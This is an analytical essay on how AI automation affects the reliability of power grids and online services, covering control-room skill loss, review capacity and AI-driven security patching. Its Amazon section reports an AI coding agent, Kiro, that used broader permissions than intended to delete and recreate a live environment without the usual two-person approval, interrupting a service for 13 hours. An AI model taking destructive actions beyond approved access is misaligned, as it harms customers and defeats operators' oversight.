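| Seconds | Relays, frequency response, automatic load shedding | Choose the settings beforehand | Calculating the settings |
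| Minutes | Changing power stations' output, switching lines, manual load shedding | Judge the situation and give orders | Recommending the orders or giving them |
| Hours to days | Diagnosis, black start, repair | Find the cause, coordinate with other companies, work on site | Much of the diagnosis and planning, little of the work on site |
| Months to years | Investigations, new rules | Collect evidence, settle disagreements, decide who pays | Analysing records and drafting, but not the authority to decide |

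Relays and automatic load shedding protect a grid in the first few seconds of a disturbance, when nobody can help, so putting AI in the control room would not change them. Staff matter most in the minutes that follow. In 2021, operators saved the Texas grid by ordering manual load shedding, and in 2026, PJM's control room corrected the surplus of power after data centres in Virginia disconnected. AI could take over this work more easily than repairs, because the work is mostly reading screens and giving instructions.

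### How operators work around the design

The researchers Emery Roe and Paul Schulman spent years observing and interviewing control-room staff, including those of California's grid operator. In *A control room metric for evaluating success and failure* (2011), they contrast a grid with a nuclear plant. The plant's owner keeps it running steadily by keeping conditions stable, with guards, fixed procedures and constant output. A grid's staff cannot control the weather, demand or a distant line failure, so they keep the supply steady by changing what they do.

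The researchers describe four ways of working:

- *Just in case*: conditions are calm, and staff explore options they may need later.
- *Just in time*: conditions are unstable, and staff invent or combine options as they go.
- *Just for now*: few options remain, and staff use quick fixes that carry a high risk.
- *Just this way*: the options have nearly run out, and staff impose a single emergency plan on everyone, such as load shedding.

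On this account, a crisis begins for the staff when they start to run out of options, which can happen well before any customer loses service. In Texas, fast reserves had fallen below ERCOT's target by 12:09 a.m., 71 minutes before the first order to disconnect customers.

Operators do some things that aren't part of any system's design. *An Interconnectivity Framework for Analyzing and Demarcating Real-Time Operations Across Critical Infrastructures*, a later paper from the same research, describes how grid staff and local utilities tried to avoid rolling blackouts by asking customers directly to use less electricity. In interviews in Oregon and Washington, water managers said their crews also clear snow from roads, and would clear important roads in an emergency if the roads department could not. These arrangements depend on people who know what other organizations can do.

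Roe writes in *A National Academy of Reliable Infrastructure Management* (2021) that operators' skill often makes up for defective technology, design and regulation. He adds that nobody regularly counts the disasters operators avert. A company that knows exactly what its control-room staff cost therefore can't tell how much they save.

The evidence has a similar gap because it comes from interviews and observation, mostly in organizations that were coping well, and nobody can rerun the same days without the operators. Roe also has a stake in the profession's standing, since he is proposing a national academy for it. Bernabeu and colleagues made a rare attempt to quantify the same claim. They simulated a separate incident at PJM in early 2016, ten years before the data centres in Virginia disconnected, and estimated how much the control room had reduced the risk of a cascade.

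Roe proposes judging any new control-room technology by whether it gives operators more options or fewer. He says he never met an operator who opposed an innovation that gave them more options. GridOptions seems to pass this test, because it shows staff in a grid control room several plans for relieving an overloaded line, and they choose one and carry it out. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) lists it among the first AI tools of this kind in a working control room. But a tool that passes at first can still fail ten years later if staff who have always picked from its list can no longer make a plan of their own.

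### What automation takes away

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with the rest. The person who used to control a plant now watches a machine do it and has to take over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than normal operation, but the operator has had less practice.

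Even a practiced operator who takes over suddenly has to act without a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop one. Constant monitoring is also difficult, because even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when little is happening. An alarm can monitor the plant instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

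Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a cooling pump is wearing out, a controller can run it faster and keep the temperature normal until the pump can't go any faster. Bainbridge therefore thought that automatic systems "should fail obviously". This conflicts with graceful degradation, which is part of the third premise of the case for bounded failure. Designers can have both if a system keeps serving customers after a fault and warns staff prominently, but a system that reports itself as healthy because the service still works won't give that warning.

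The concern she reported that matters most for judging early uses of AI is that the automated plants of her day were relying on staff who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. A control room that adopts AI today has the same advantage while its present staff stay. Good results in the first few years are therefore weak evidence of how well people will take over from the AI in twenty years.

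Airliners have become more automated and much safer since 1983, which seems to count against Bainbridge's argument. But airlines also spend heavily on simulator training, as she recommended. She wrote that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training. For failures that develop within seconds, she called for a reliable automatic response instead of a human one. If no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she said the plant should not be built.

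### How much slower is a takeover?

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students manage simulated air traffic. For half of the students, software found aircraft on a collision course and moved one of them to a different altitude. For the others, it only highlighted pairs at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students decided whether to act. The software missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts in both groups.

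Students with the more automatic version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed, but they did not resolve significantly fewer of them. A 12-second delay would have used about 4% of the time ERCOT's staff had to spare in 2021, so on this evidence a slower takeover is more dangerous for an aircraft than for a grid.

The delay in a real control room could be much longer. These students had practised by hand just before, so the experiment measured lost attention but didn't test for lost skill. Their software also failed one time in five, which gave them much more reason to stay alert than people have when they use grid software that fails once a year.

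### Do people lose the skill itself?

No study has measured this in grid operators. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Two recent studies tested how well doctors did without the AI after a period of using it.

| | Poland, 2025 | Norway, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
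| Examinations without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma, a growth that can become cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Finds before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% experienced, 31.9% less experienced |
| Finds without AI, after using it | 22.4% | 27.2% experienced, 36.3% less experienced |

The Polish result attracted wide attention as a first sign of skill loss from AI in real medical work. The study compared two three-month periods, so seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain some of the drop, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) add that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, and that the average number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly.

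*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Norwegian trial, which was planned in advance and followed each doctor before, during and after using AI. The trial found no significant change in either group once the AI was gone. The less experienced doctors' rise to 36.3% disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

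This weakens the case for skill loss but does not refute it. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian figures are compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The doctors also used the AI for months, not a whole career.

Studies of learning are also mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports an experiment in which Shen and Tamkin randomly gave some of 52 software developers an AI assistant while they learned a new task. Those with the assistant did not work significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later test without it. Developers who had handed the work to the assistant scored lowest. But *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students who studied with AI learned about a quarter more in a session than those without it, and were still ahead a week later. How people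 use an assistant probably matters more than whether they have one.

Aviation research shows that pilots who rely on automation mostly keep their manual flying skills but get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, the three tasks that make up almost all of a grid operator's job.

### Why a better system can leave a weaker backup

Even a careful organization can let its people's skills decline. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organization that uses both people and an automatic checker to find errors. While the checker is working, a better one leaves fewer errors for skilled people to catch, so the organization has less reason to pay for practice. In their numerical example, an organization with the better checker stops routine practice.

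| | Less informative checker | More informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors found when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

If the checker is out of service 1% of the time, the organization with the better checker still misses far fewer errors on average, about 1.5% compared with 13.3%. During an interruption, however, it misses more than three times as many as the other organization. These figures come from a model, not measurements, but they show how AI could make failures rarer and the remaining ones larger.

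The average is also misleading if the checker tends to fail in an emergency. During Cloudflare's outages in 2025, its staff couldn't get to the tools they needed to restore service. A grid company whose AI runs in a distant data centre could lose access to it in a blackout, so it has good reason to run such tools on its own computers.

### Amazon's AI agent incidents

The best-known incidents in which AI changed, or helped to change, a live system happened at Amazon. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes on its own. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, cited a Financial Times report that the agent deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, and that a system customers use was interrupted for 13 hours.

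Kiro normally needs approval from two people before its changes take effect. In this case it had the permissions of the engineer running it, which a human error had made broader than expected, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of the newspaper's unnamed sources, who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

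Amazon replied that the cause was "misconfigured access controls", not AI, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The Financial Times had reported a second outage, and Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false". According to The Decoder, Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

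The two accounts differ mainly on what to call the cause. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment. But a second approval is supposed to catch such a mistake whether a person or software makes it, and this deletion went ahead without one. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests it also thinks the missing check mattered. The failure stayed small because the boundary between regions kept it from spreading.

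In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in a week. One stopped customers from paying, opening their accounts or seeing prices for six hours, according to *Governing AI Agents*, an article from the Wharton business school. An internal briefing note obtained by the Financial Times described a "trend of incidents" involving changes made with AI. The note listed uses of AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" among the contributing factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

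Amazon disputes this too. It told Fortune that there is no such requirement, that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI-written code caused none of them (Rogelberg 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). In that incident, an engineer followed incorrect advice that an AI agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki, according to Retail Gazette's *Amazon reviews AI processes after website outages disrupt shoppers*.

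In Amazon's own account, a person stood between the AI and the website and the mistake still got through, which is a reason to be wary of relying on approval. A senior engineer's sign-off would have helped only if that engineer had known the wiki was out of date or had checked whether it was.

Reviewers also have limited time. Suppose ten senior engineers can each spend two hours a day on reviews. If their teams produce 60 changes a day, each change gets 20 minutes. If AI raises the number to 240, each gets five. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that AI now writes about three-quarters of new code at Google and engineers approve it. People who have to approve a long series of requests stop paying close attention to them, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls approval fatigue. The paper also cites research in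 which experienced developers assumed that code was correct because it had passed its automatic tests.

### How AI could strengthen protection

Several of the failures in the record came from human mistakes. In 2006 E.ON Netz's staff switched off a power line without calculating the consequences, and in 2025 Optus's engineers skipped a step that would have diverted emergency calls. Supporters of the bounded view can argue that AI will prevent more failures of this kind than it causes.

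Some of the best protections need neither people nor AI. Automatic rollback, for example, works equally well whether or not staff have kept their skills. AI could extend it by detecting subtler signs of trouble than a fixed limit on errors can. Rollback would still be less useful against dormant faults such as Microsoft's in 2026.

AI can also help preserve the lessons of an outage. Engineers who remember it eventually leave, and a busy reviewer may forget the rule that came out of it. Cloudflare's AI tools check every code change against such rules, however long ago the outage was. This addresses one of the main weaknesses of hardening, but only for lessons that somebody has turned into a rule.

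Faster diagnosis would shorten many outages. Grid staff can receive 1,000 alarms in an hour during a disturbance. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from a US national laboratory, describes an assistant called eGridGPT that would sort through them. It would also automate outage studies, running 1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes. These are proposed uses, not results from a real disturbance.

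A similar tool might have helped Optus in 2025. Software that scanned every complaint to the call centre as it arrived could have linked the reports of failed emergency calls hours before managers did.

Faster diagnosis does little to shorten an outage if most of the time goes into other work. In Microsoft's 2026 incident, finding out why the servers were overloaded took about three of the 24 hours, so an instant answer would have shortened the incident by at most about an eighth unless AI had also helped to write and install the fix. After a blackout, most of the time goes into restarting power stations and reconnecting customers in stages.

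The Norwegian colonoscopy trial gives some measured evidence that AI helps people while it is running. Less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with AI, up from 31.9% before, while experienced doctors did no better with it. If control rooms follow the same pattern, AI will most help new staff, who have not yet learned to do the job without it.

AI may also help train operators. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) note that expert grid operators have little time to mentor newcomers. They propose an assistant that would let trainees run grid simulations without first mastering each program, so that they could practise on more situations than they would meet at work.

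### Keeping people able to take over

The law already requires practice in some industries. An American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take a yearly operating test. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

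Rules based on hours would mean less in a control room where AI does most of the work, because an operator could complete every shift without making a difficult decision. Gan and Gan propose testing what people can do with the tool switched off. A grid company could put staff in a simulator, disable the AI without warning and record how many faults they find and how quickly. PNNL, another US national laboratory, has run simulator training for operators from four utilities, asking them questions during the sessions to measure how well they understood the state of the grid (PNNL). It encourages utilities to take part by offering credit towards the certification that NERC requires.

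Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. A grid company could do this on quiet days by having staff plan the next hour's dispatch before they see the AI's plan. Comparing the two plans would also test the AI. Simulators are better for rare emergencies, but they can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses.

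Staff numbers matter because a company cannot train a replacement during a blackout. Suppose a control room needs ten people who can run it by hand, recruits take three years to become useful, and a tenth of the trained staff leave or lose the skill each year. The company has to start with 14 trained people to have about ten left after three years. If it cuts down to ten and plans to recruit when necessary, it will be short-staffed for years.

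Manual fallback also requires equipment that works without the AI. Bainbridge relayed a suggestion to wire the most important measurements directly to displays and leave only the details to software. Staff also need a way to give orders by telephone. Cloudflare's rehearsal of its backup access shows that a software company can hold drills for its fallback systems.

### Who would pay for it?

A company that pays for human skill receives only part of the benefit, because customers bear most of the losses from a long outage. In Gan and Gan's example, an organization invests nothing in human skill if it bears less than about 3% to 6% of the harm, depending on how long interruptions last. These thresholds depend on the numbers Gan and Gan chose, but the electricity seller in the earlier Texas example lost only about 0.3% as much as its customers did.

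Workers can also take their skills to a competitor. In Singh and colleagues' model, this usually discourages a company from investing in those skills, although companies that cannot offer higher pay may compete for good staff by offering jobs that build skill. That competition favours people already skilled over the beginners who most need practice. Losing skills to competitors is probably a smaller problem for grids than for software companies, because much of what a grid operator knows is about one particular network.

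More reliable AI reduces the incentive further, since a company that expects to need its backup once in ten years will pay less for it than one that needs it every month. Regulated utilities have another reason to prefer machines, because they can earn a return on approved equipment but usually only recover the costs of wages and training.

Customers and the regulators acting for them therefore have the strongest interest in human backup, but customers cannot buy it individually. Reactor operators stay in practice because the law requires it and inspectors check. Encouragement alone has worked less well. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency could not determine how often pilots did so.

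## Which protections need change to be slow?

Skilled control-room staff help once a failure has started. Testing, staged rollouts and hardening are meant to prevent failures or keep them small, and all three need time between changes. Supporters of the conditional view argue that AI shortens this time because companies make more changes and have to make them faster.

### How the number of changes affects outages

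Suppose one change in 1,000 causes an outage.

| Changes a month | Share that cause an outage | Expected outages a month | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000, with hurried testing | 2 in 1,000 | 2 | 86% |

A company that used to have an outage every ten months now has one every two weeks. If it tested as carefully as before, it would have one a month, still ten times the original rate.

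Hurrying also weakens staged rollouts. Suppose a fault appears only during the Monday morning peak. A release that spends a week with a tenth of the users always passes through one such peak before it reaches everyone. If the stage lasts only a day and is equally likely to start on any day of the week, it misses the peak six times out of seven, and the fault reaches everyone.

Finding the cause of an outage becomes harder too. At 100 changes a month, engineers who suspect a change from the past week have about 23 to check. At 1,000 a month they have about 233, and they may be unable to undo the faulty one because later changes depend on it.

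Learning from an incident takes the longest. If an investigation and its repairs take two months, a company with an outage every ten months will usually finish before the next one, but a company with two outages a month will have four more before it finishes. Cloudflare's December 2025 outage came 17 days after the one in November, before the company had finished the repairs.

The calculation assumes that each change stays as risky as before, which need not be true. Engineers can divide a large change into small ones that are easier to test and undo. If each of 1,000 small changes carries a tenth of the original risk, the expected number of outages stays at 0.1 a month. Surveys by DORA, a Google research programme, have usually found that a smaller share of releases fail at software teams that release more often. This correlation may exist only because good teams do both. DORA's 2024 and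 2025 reports associated greater use of AI with less stable releases.

### Security patches and the cost of waiting

A company can choose when to release a new feature, but it has much less choice about a *patch*, a correction for a flaw that attackers could use. AI models have found thousands of such flaws within a few months, according to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026). Administrators therefore have to install patches more often, with less time to prepare each one.

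Delaying patches has also become more dangerous. A document from a June hearing of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes attackers who use AI to exploit newly disclosed flaws before companies apply the patches. One North Korean group sent an AI model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse ways of exploiting flaws.

Suppose a successful attack would cost a company $10 million and an outage would cost it $2 million. A patch has a 4% chance of causing an outage if the company installs it untested, and each day of testing halves that chance. The table shows the expected cost of an outage plus the expected cost of an attack while the company waits.

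| Days of testing | Chance that the patch causes an outage | Expected cost if the chance of an attack is 0.15% a day | Expected cost if it is 0.6% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| 1 | 2% | $55,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 1% | $50,000 | $140,000 |
| 4 | 0.25% | $65,000 | $245,000 |

When attacks are less likely, the company should test for two days. If AI makes attacks four times as likely, it should install the patch at once and accept four times the risk of an outage. That decision is sensible for the company, but if 1,000 companies install the same patch at once, about 40 will have an outage instead of 10, all on the same day. Customers who could have turned to a competitor may be unable to because the competitor is down as well.

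### The outages of 12 to 17 November 2026

A week of outages in November 2026 seemed to show this happening. Lorin Hochstein, who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, collected nine incidents and their reported causes in *Incidents in the news* (2026). The table also draws on *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026).

| Date | Organization | Effect | Cause reported by 18 November |
|---|---|---|---|
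| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | Email and other services failed for nearly a day | Dormant defect dating from July |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Flights across the US could not depart | Installation of a router |
| 13 November | Workday, which sells payroll and personnel software | Outage at more than 10,000 companies | Backup site wrote to live databases |
| 13 November | Anthropic | Errors in its AI services | None |
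| 16 November | United Airlines | Pilots could not get final aircraft weights | None |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Customers could not log in or move money | Software bug in the bank's own systems |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Classified network slowed down | Patch for flaws in PHP, a programming language |
| 17 November | Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay and other services failed | Internal update |
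| 17 November | Marriott | Customers could not sign in | None |

Wall Street executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that attempts to fix flaws found by AI had caused the week's outages, according to three unnamed people who knew of the conversations. Their account appeared in a Washington Sun report that Slashdot quotes in *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026). A congressional official said organizations were installing many patches at once, "more than the system was designed for".

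Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also said companies were patching "on much larger scale" than before, Deutscher reports. On 24 November, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, attributed recent glitches at banks to AI-related security patching, according to Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*.

Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, gave a slightly different explanation. He said that organizations were putting new technology on top of very old computers, and that it seemed to overwhelm them. In *‘What the hell is going on?’*, Geller (2026) likewise expects businesses to struggle as AI keeps finding serious flaws in ageing systems. If so, a company that replaces its equipment slowly is still exposed to fast change, because it has to install this year's patches on decades-old machines.

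Hochstein pointed out, however, that only the NSA incident had an explicit public link to patching. The NSA had first attributed the problem to "scheduled routine maintenance". Installing a patch can be routine maintenance, so the two descriptions are compatible, but the link to AI depends on what the agency reportedly told Congress.

The banks' explanation is plausible but hard to check. JPMorgan's bug could have arrived with a patch, though the bank did not say so publicly. Moynihan's statement is stronger evidence than an unnamed source's, but a bank has reason to prefer this explanation to one that blames its own testing. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some patches for flaws found by AI did cause failures, but it does not show how many of the week's failures they explain.

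The number of incidents is also weak evidence. After two very large outages, journalists were more likely to report small ones they might have ignored a month earlier, such as Marriott's sign-in trouble.

### What officials found later

Later findings do not indicate that hurried patching caused the two largest outages. Microsoft's final report traced its failure to a fix that had been rolled out in stages over several weeks.

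The FAA's failure began with a planned upgrade from copper lines to optical fibre. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, described the preliminary findings to Congress on 1 December, as Wilkinson (2026), in *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, reports:

1. On 21 October a technician from the contractor L3Harris tried to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. The installation failed and work stopped.
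2. The technician returned on 13 November and had trouble again. The main fibre line had a fault that he did not know about, and it kept the router from configuring itself properly.
3. He eventually forced the installation through.
4. The wrongly configured router sent a flood of signals over a backup copper line, and the flood spread through the network.

L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which the switch from copper to fibre made worse. The router's manufacturer says the device "functioned as it was configured by the installer" (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Both companies have a commercial interest in their version. The two explanations may not fully conflict, because a bad installation can expose an incompatibility that tests missed.

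The flood of about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds destabilized 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. According to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*, the agency stopped departures as a precaution. Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., nearly five hours after the trouble began. Airlines cancelled 12,462 flights, though not all because of the stop.

This case suggests that slowness alone does not make change safe. The FAA's contractor had 23 days between the two attempts, and nobody used them to find the fault in the line. A lesson from 2009 had not lasted either. That year, a technician from Harris, which later became part of L3Harris, misconfigured a router and delayed 820 flights, as Hanson notes. The transport department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide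 ground stop to Senators* (2026).

The upgrade requires the FAA to convert more than 3,600 routers. If one conversion in 1,000 went this badly, the programme would cause three or four such failures whether it took two years or ten. Going slowly helps only if engineers find the cause of the first failure before they install the rest. After the ground stop, the FAA switched off the suspect function on about 60 other routers and halted new installations, which was possible because most of the conversions were still to come. But Bedford also told Congress that the replacement for the failing network was late, so each month of delay keeps air traffic dependent on the old one.

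The nine incidents are better evidence about change in general than about AI. At least five began with a change or other planned work: a months-old fix at Microsoft, a new router at the FAA, a backup test at Workday, a patch at the NSA and an update at Apple. That fits the old estimate by Google's engineers that changes cause roughly 70% of outages.

The week's outages also give some support to the view that failures stay bounded. According to Kerravala, they appear to have been unrelated, so several large systems failed within days without bringing one another down. The clearest case of a failure spreading was in banking, where JPMorgan's problems delayed transfers involving other banks.

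### Rules for data centres

Rule-making is slower than patching, and here it has to keep up with a physical change. Data centres are growing quickly, and a fault on one power line can make many of them disconnect at once. Most of the regulatory dates below come from FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026).

| Date | Event |
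|---|---|
| 10 July 2024 | Data centres using about 1,500 MW disconnect in northern Virginia |
| 8 January 2025 | NERC publishes a review of the incident |
| 17 February 2025 | A second disconnection of about the same size |
| September 2025 | NERC issues an alert about large loads |
| 23 October 2025 | The Energy Secretary directs FERC to consider rules for connecting large loads |
| 18 March 2026 | NERC's standards committee authorizes work on a data-centre standard |
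| May 2026 | NERC issues another alert |
| 16 July 2026 | FERC orders NERC to submit standards |
| 22 July 2026 | Data centres using about 3,800 MW disconnect |
| 31 December 2026 | Deadline for the first standards |
| 1 March 2027 | Deadline for NERC's plan for further standards |
| 2027 | Further standards, probably including ride-through |

NERC's alerts can require companies to report what they have done about a risk, but cannot force them to act. Its mandatory standards bind only companies on its register, and the criteria for that register were not written for data centres. FERC therefore told NERC to revise the criteria as well as write the standards.

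The first standards are due almost 30 months after the first large event. They will cover what NERC calls essential actions for connecting data centres. FERC's order does not mention ride-through, the requirement that would most directly stop data centres from disconnecting during a brief fault. If a ride-through requirement comes in 2027, that will be at least the third year after the event that showed the need for it.

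After a standard is submitted, FERC still has to approve it, and companies then usually get time to comply. If approval takes six months and owners get 24 months to change existing equipment, as they did for freeze protection at power plants, the first standards would take full effect in mid-2029, five years after the first event.

The 2026 event was much larger than the two before it. Three events are too few to establish a trend, but the load behind them is certainly growing. NERC told FERC that demand was growing faster than at any time in two decades, and that the new loads were much larger than earlier ones and took less time to build.

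Suppose data-centre load in an area doubles every two years. If a rule takes one year to have effect, the load will by then be 1.4 times what it was when it prompted the rule. If the rule takes five years, the load will be 5.7 times as large, and there will be more to correct because most of the data centres will have been built without the rule. Without waiting for a rule, owners can change many of the settings that make a data centre disconnect, but they bear little of the cost if the grid fails.

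### Can rules and testing speed up too?

Supporters of the bounded view can reply that regulators are already moving faster. In March 2026 NERC decided to accelerate its plan, and it intends to submit standards less than ten months after authorizing the work. By comparison, the first national standard for freeze protection reached FERC more than a decade after the 2011 freeze.

NERC had already chosen the end of 2026 as its target, and FERC's order made that date mandatory without shortening the timetable. FERC also let NERC submit the standards in phases and refine them with experience. This resembles a staged rollout and avoids having to choose between a quick rule and a complete one.

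Other governments have acted even faster. Australia gave its emergency-call custodian legal powers within weeks of the second Optus failure. Spain changed its voltage rule for solar and wind farms about six weeks after its blackout.

Regulators can write a rule in weeks, but engineers still have to test and adjust each plant. In Spain, Red Eléctrica had approved less than half of the eligible capacity more than a year after the rule changed.

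The evidence on faster testing is weaker. Cloudflare makes many staged releases a week, which suggests that frequent changes can still be careful, and AI tools can speed up code checks and simulations. But much of this evidence comes from companies describing their own methods, and none of it shows that faster testing catches as many faults as slower testing.

Some tests depend on conditions that nobody can hurry. Engineers can simulate Monday's peak traffic by sending artificial requests to a test server, though Microsoft did this mostly on less powerful machines and missed the defect. They cannot bring forward a freeze like Winter Storm Uri, and Texas has not had another as cold for as long in the five winters since. Faster computers therefore shorten the calculations in testing but not the wait for rare conditions.

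### Which protections lose force

| Protection | Effect of faster change |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | Weaker, unless testing capacity grows with the number of changes |
| Staged rollout | Still catches faults that appear at once, but misses more of those that appear later |
| Rollback | Works for the latest change, less well for an older one with others built on it |
| Hardening after incidents | Weaker, because new failures arrive before repairs are complete |
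| Reliability rules | Weaker if equipment spreads faster than rules take effect |
| Certification of control equipment | Holds where the law requires it, but delays patches too |
| Relays, automatic load shedding and islanding | Little direct effect |
| Cells and regional boundaries | Little effect, if a change does not enter every part at once |
| Black start and manual fallback | Little effect, if staff practise on the current system |

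The protections in the last three rows hold up better because they work even if no one understood the latest change. A relay opens when the current passes its setting, whether the cause is a storm or a faulty program. Spare capacity also helps whether or not anyone understands the cause.

Protections such as relays and load shedding can become outdated as the grid around them changes. The relay that started the 1965 blackout had an outdated setting, and rooftop solar panels have made load shedding less effective. The faster the grid changes, the more often the owners of these protections need to check the settings.

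Boundaries can also make fast patching safer. The company in the earlier example, which faces a 0.6% chance of attack each day, could divide its service into 20 cells, patch one cell an hour, and stop if anything goes wrong. The last cell is patched 19 hours after the first, which adds about $47,500 to the expected cost of an attack even if attackers need only one unpatched cell to do full damage. But if every fault appears within the hour, an outage affects 5% of customers instead of all of them, and its expected cost falls from $80,000 to $4,000. The total of $51,500 is well below the cost of patching everything at once. A fault that stayed dormant for longer than a day would still reach all 20 cells.
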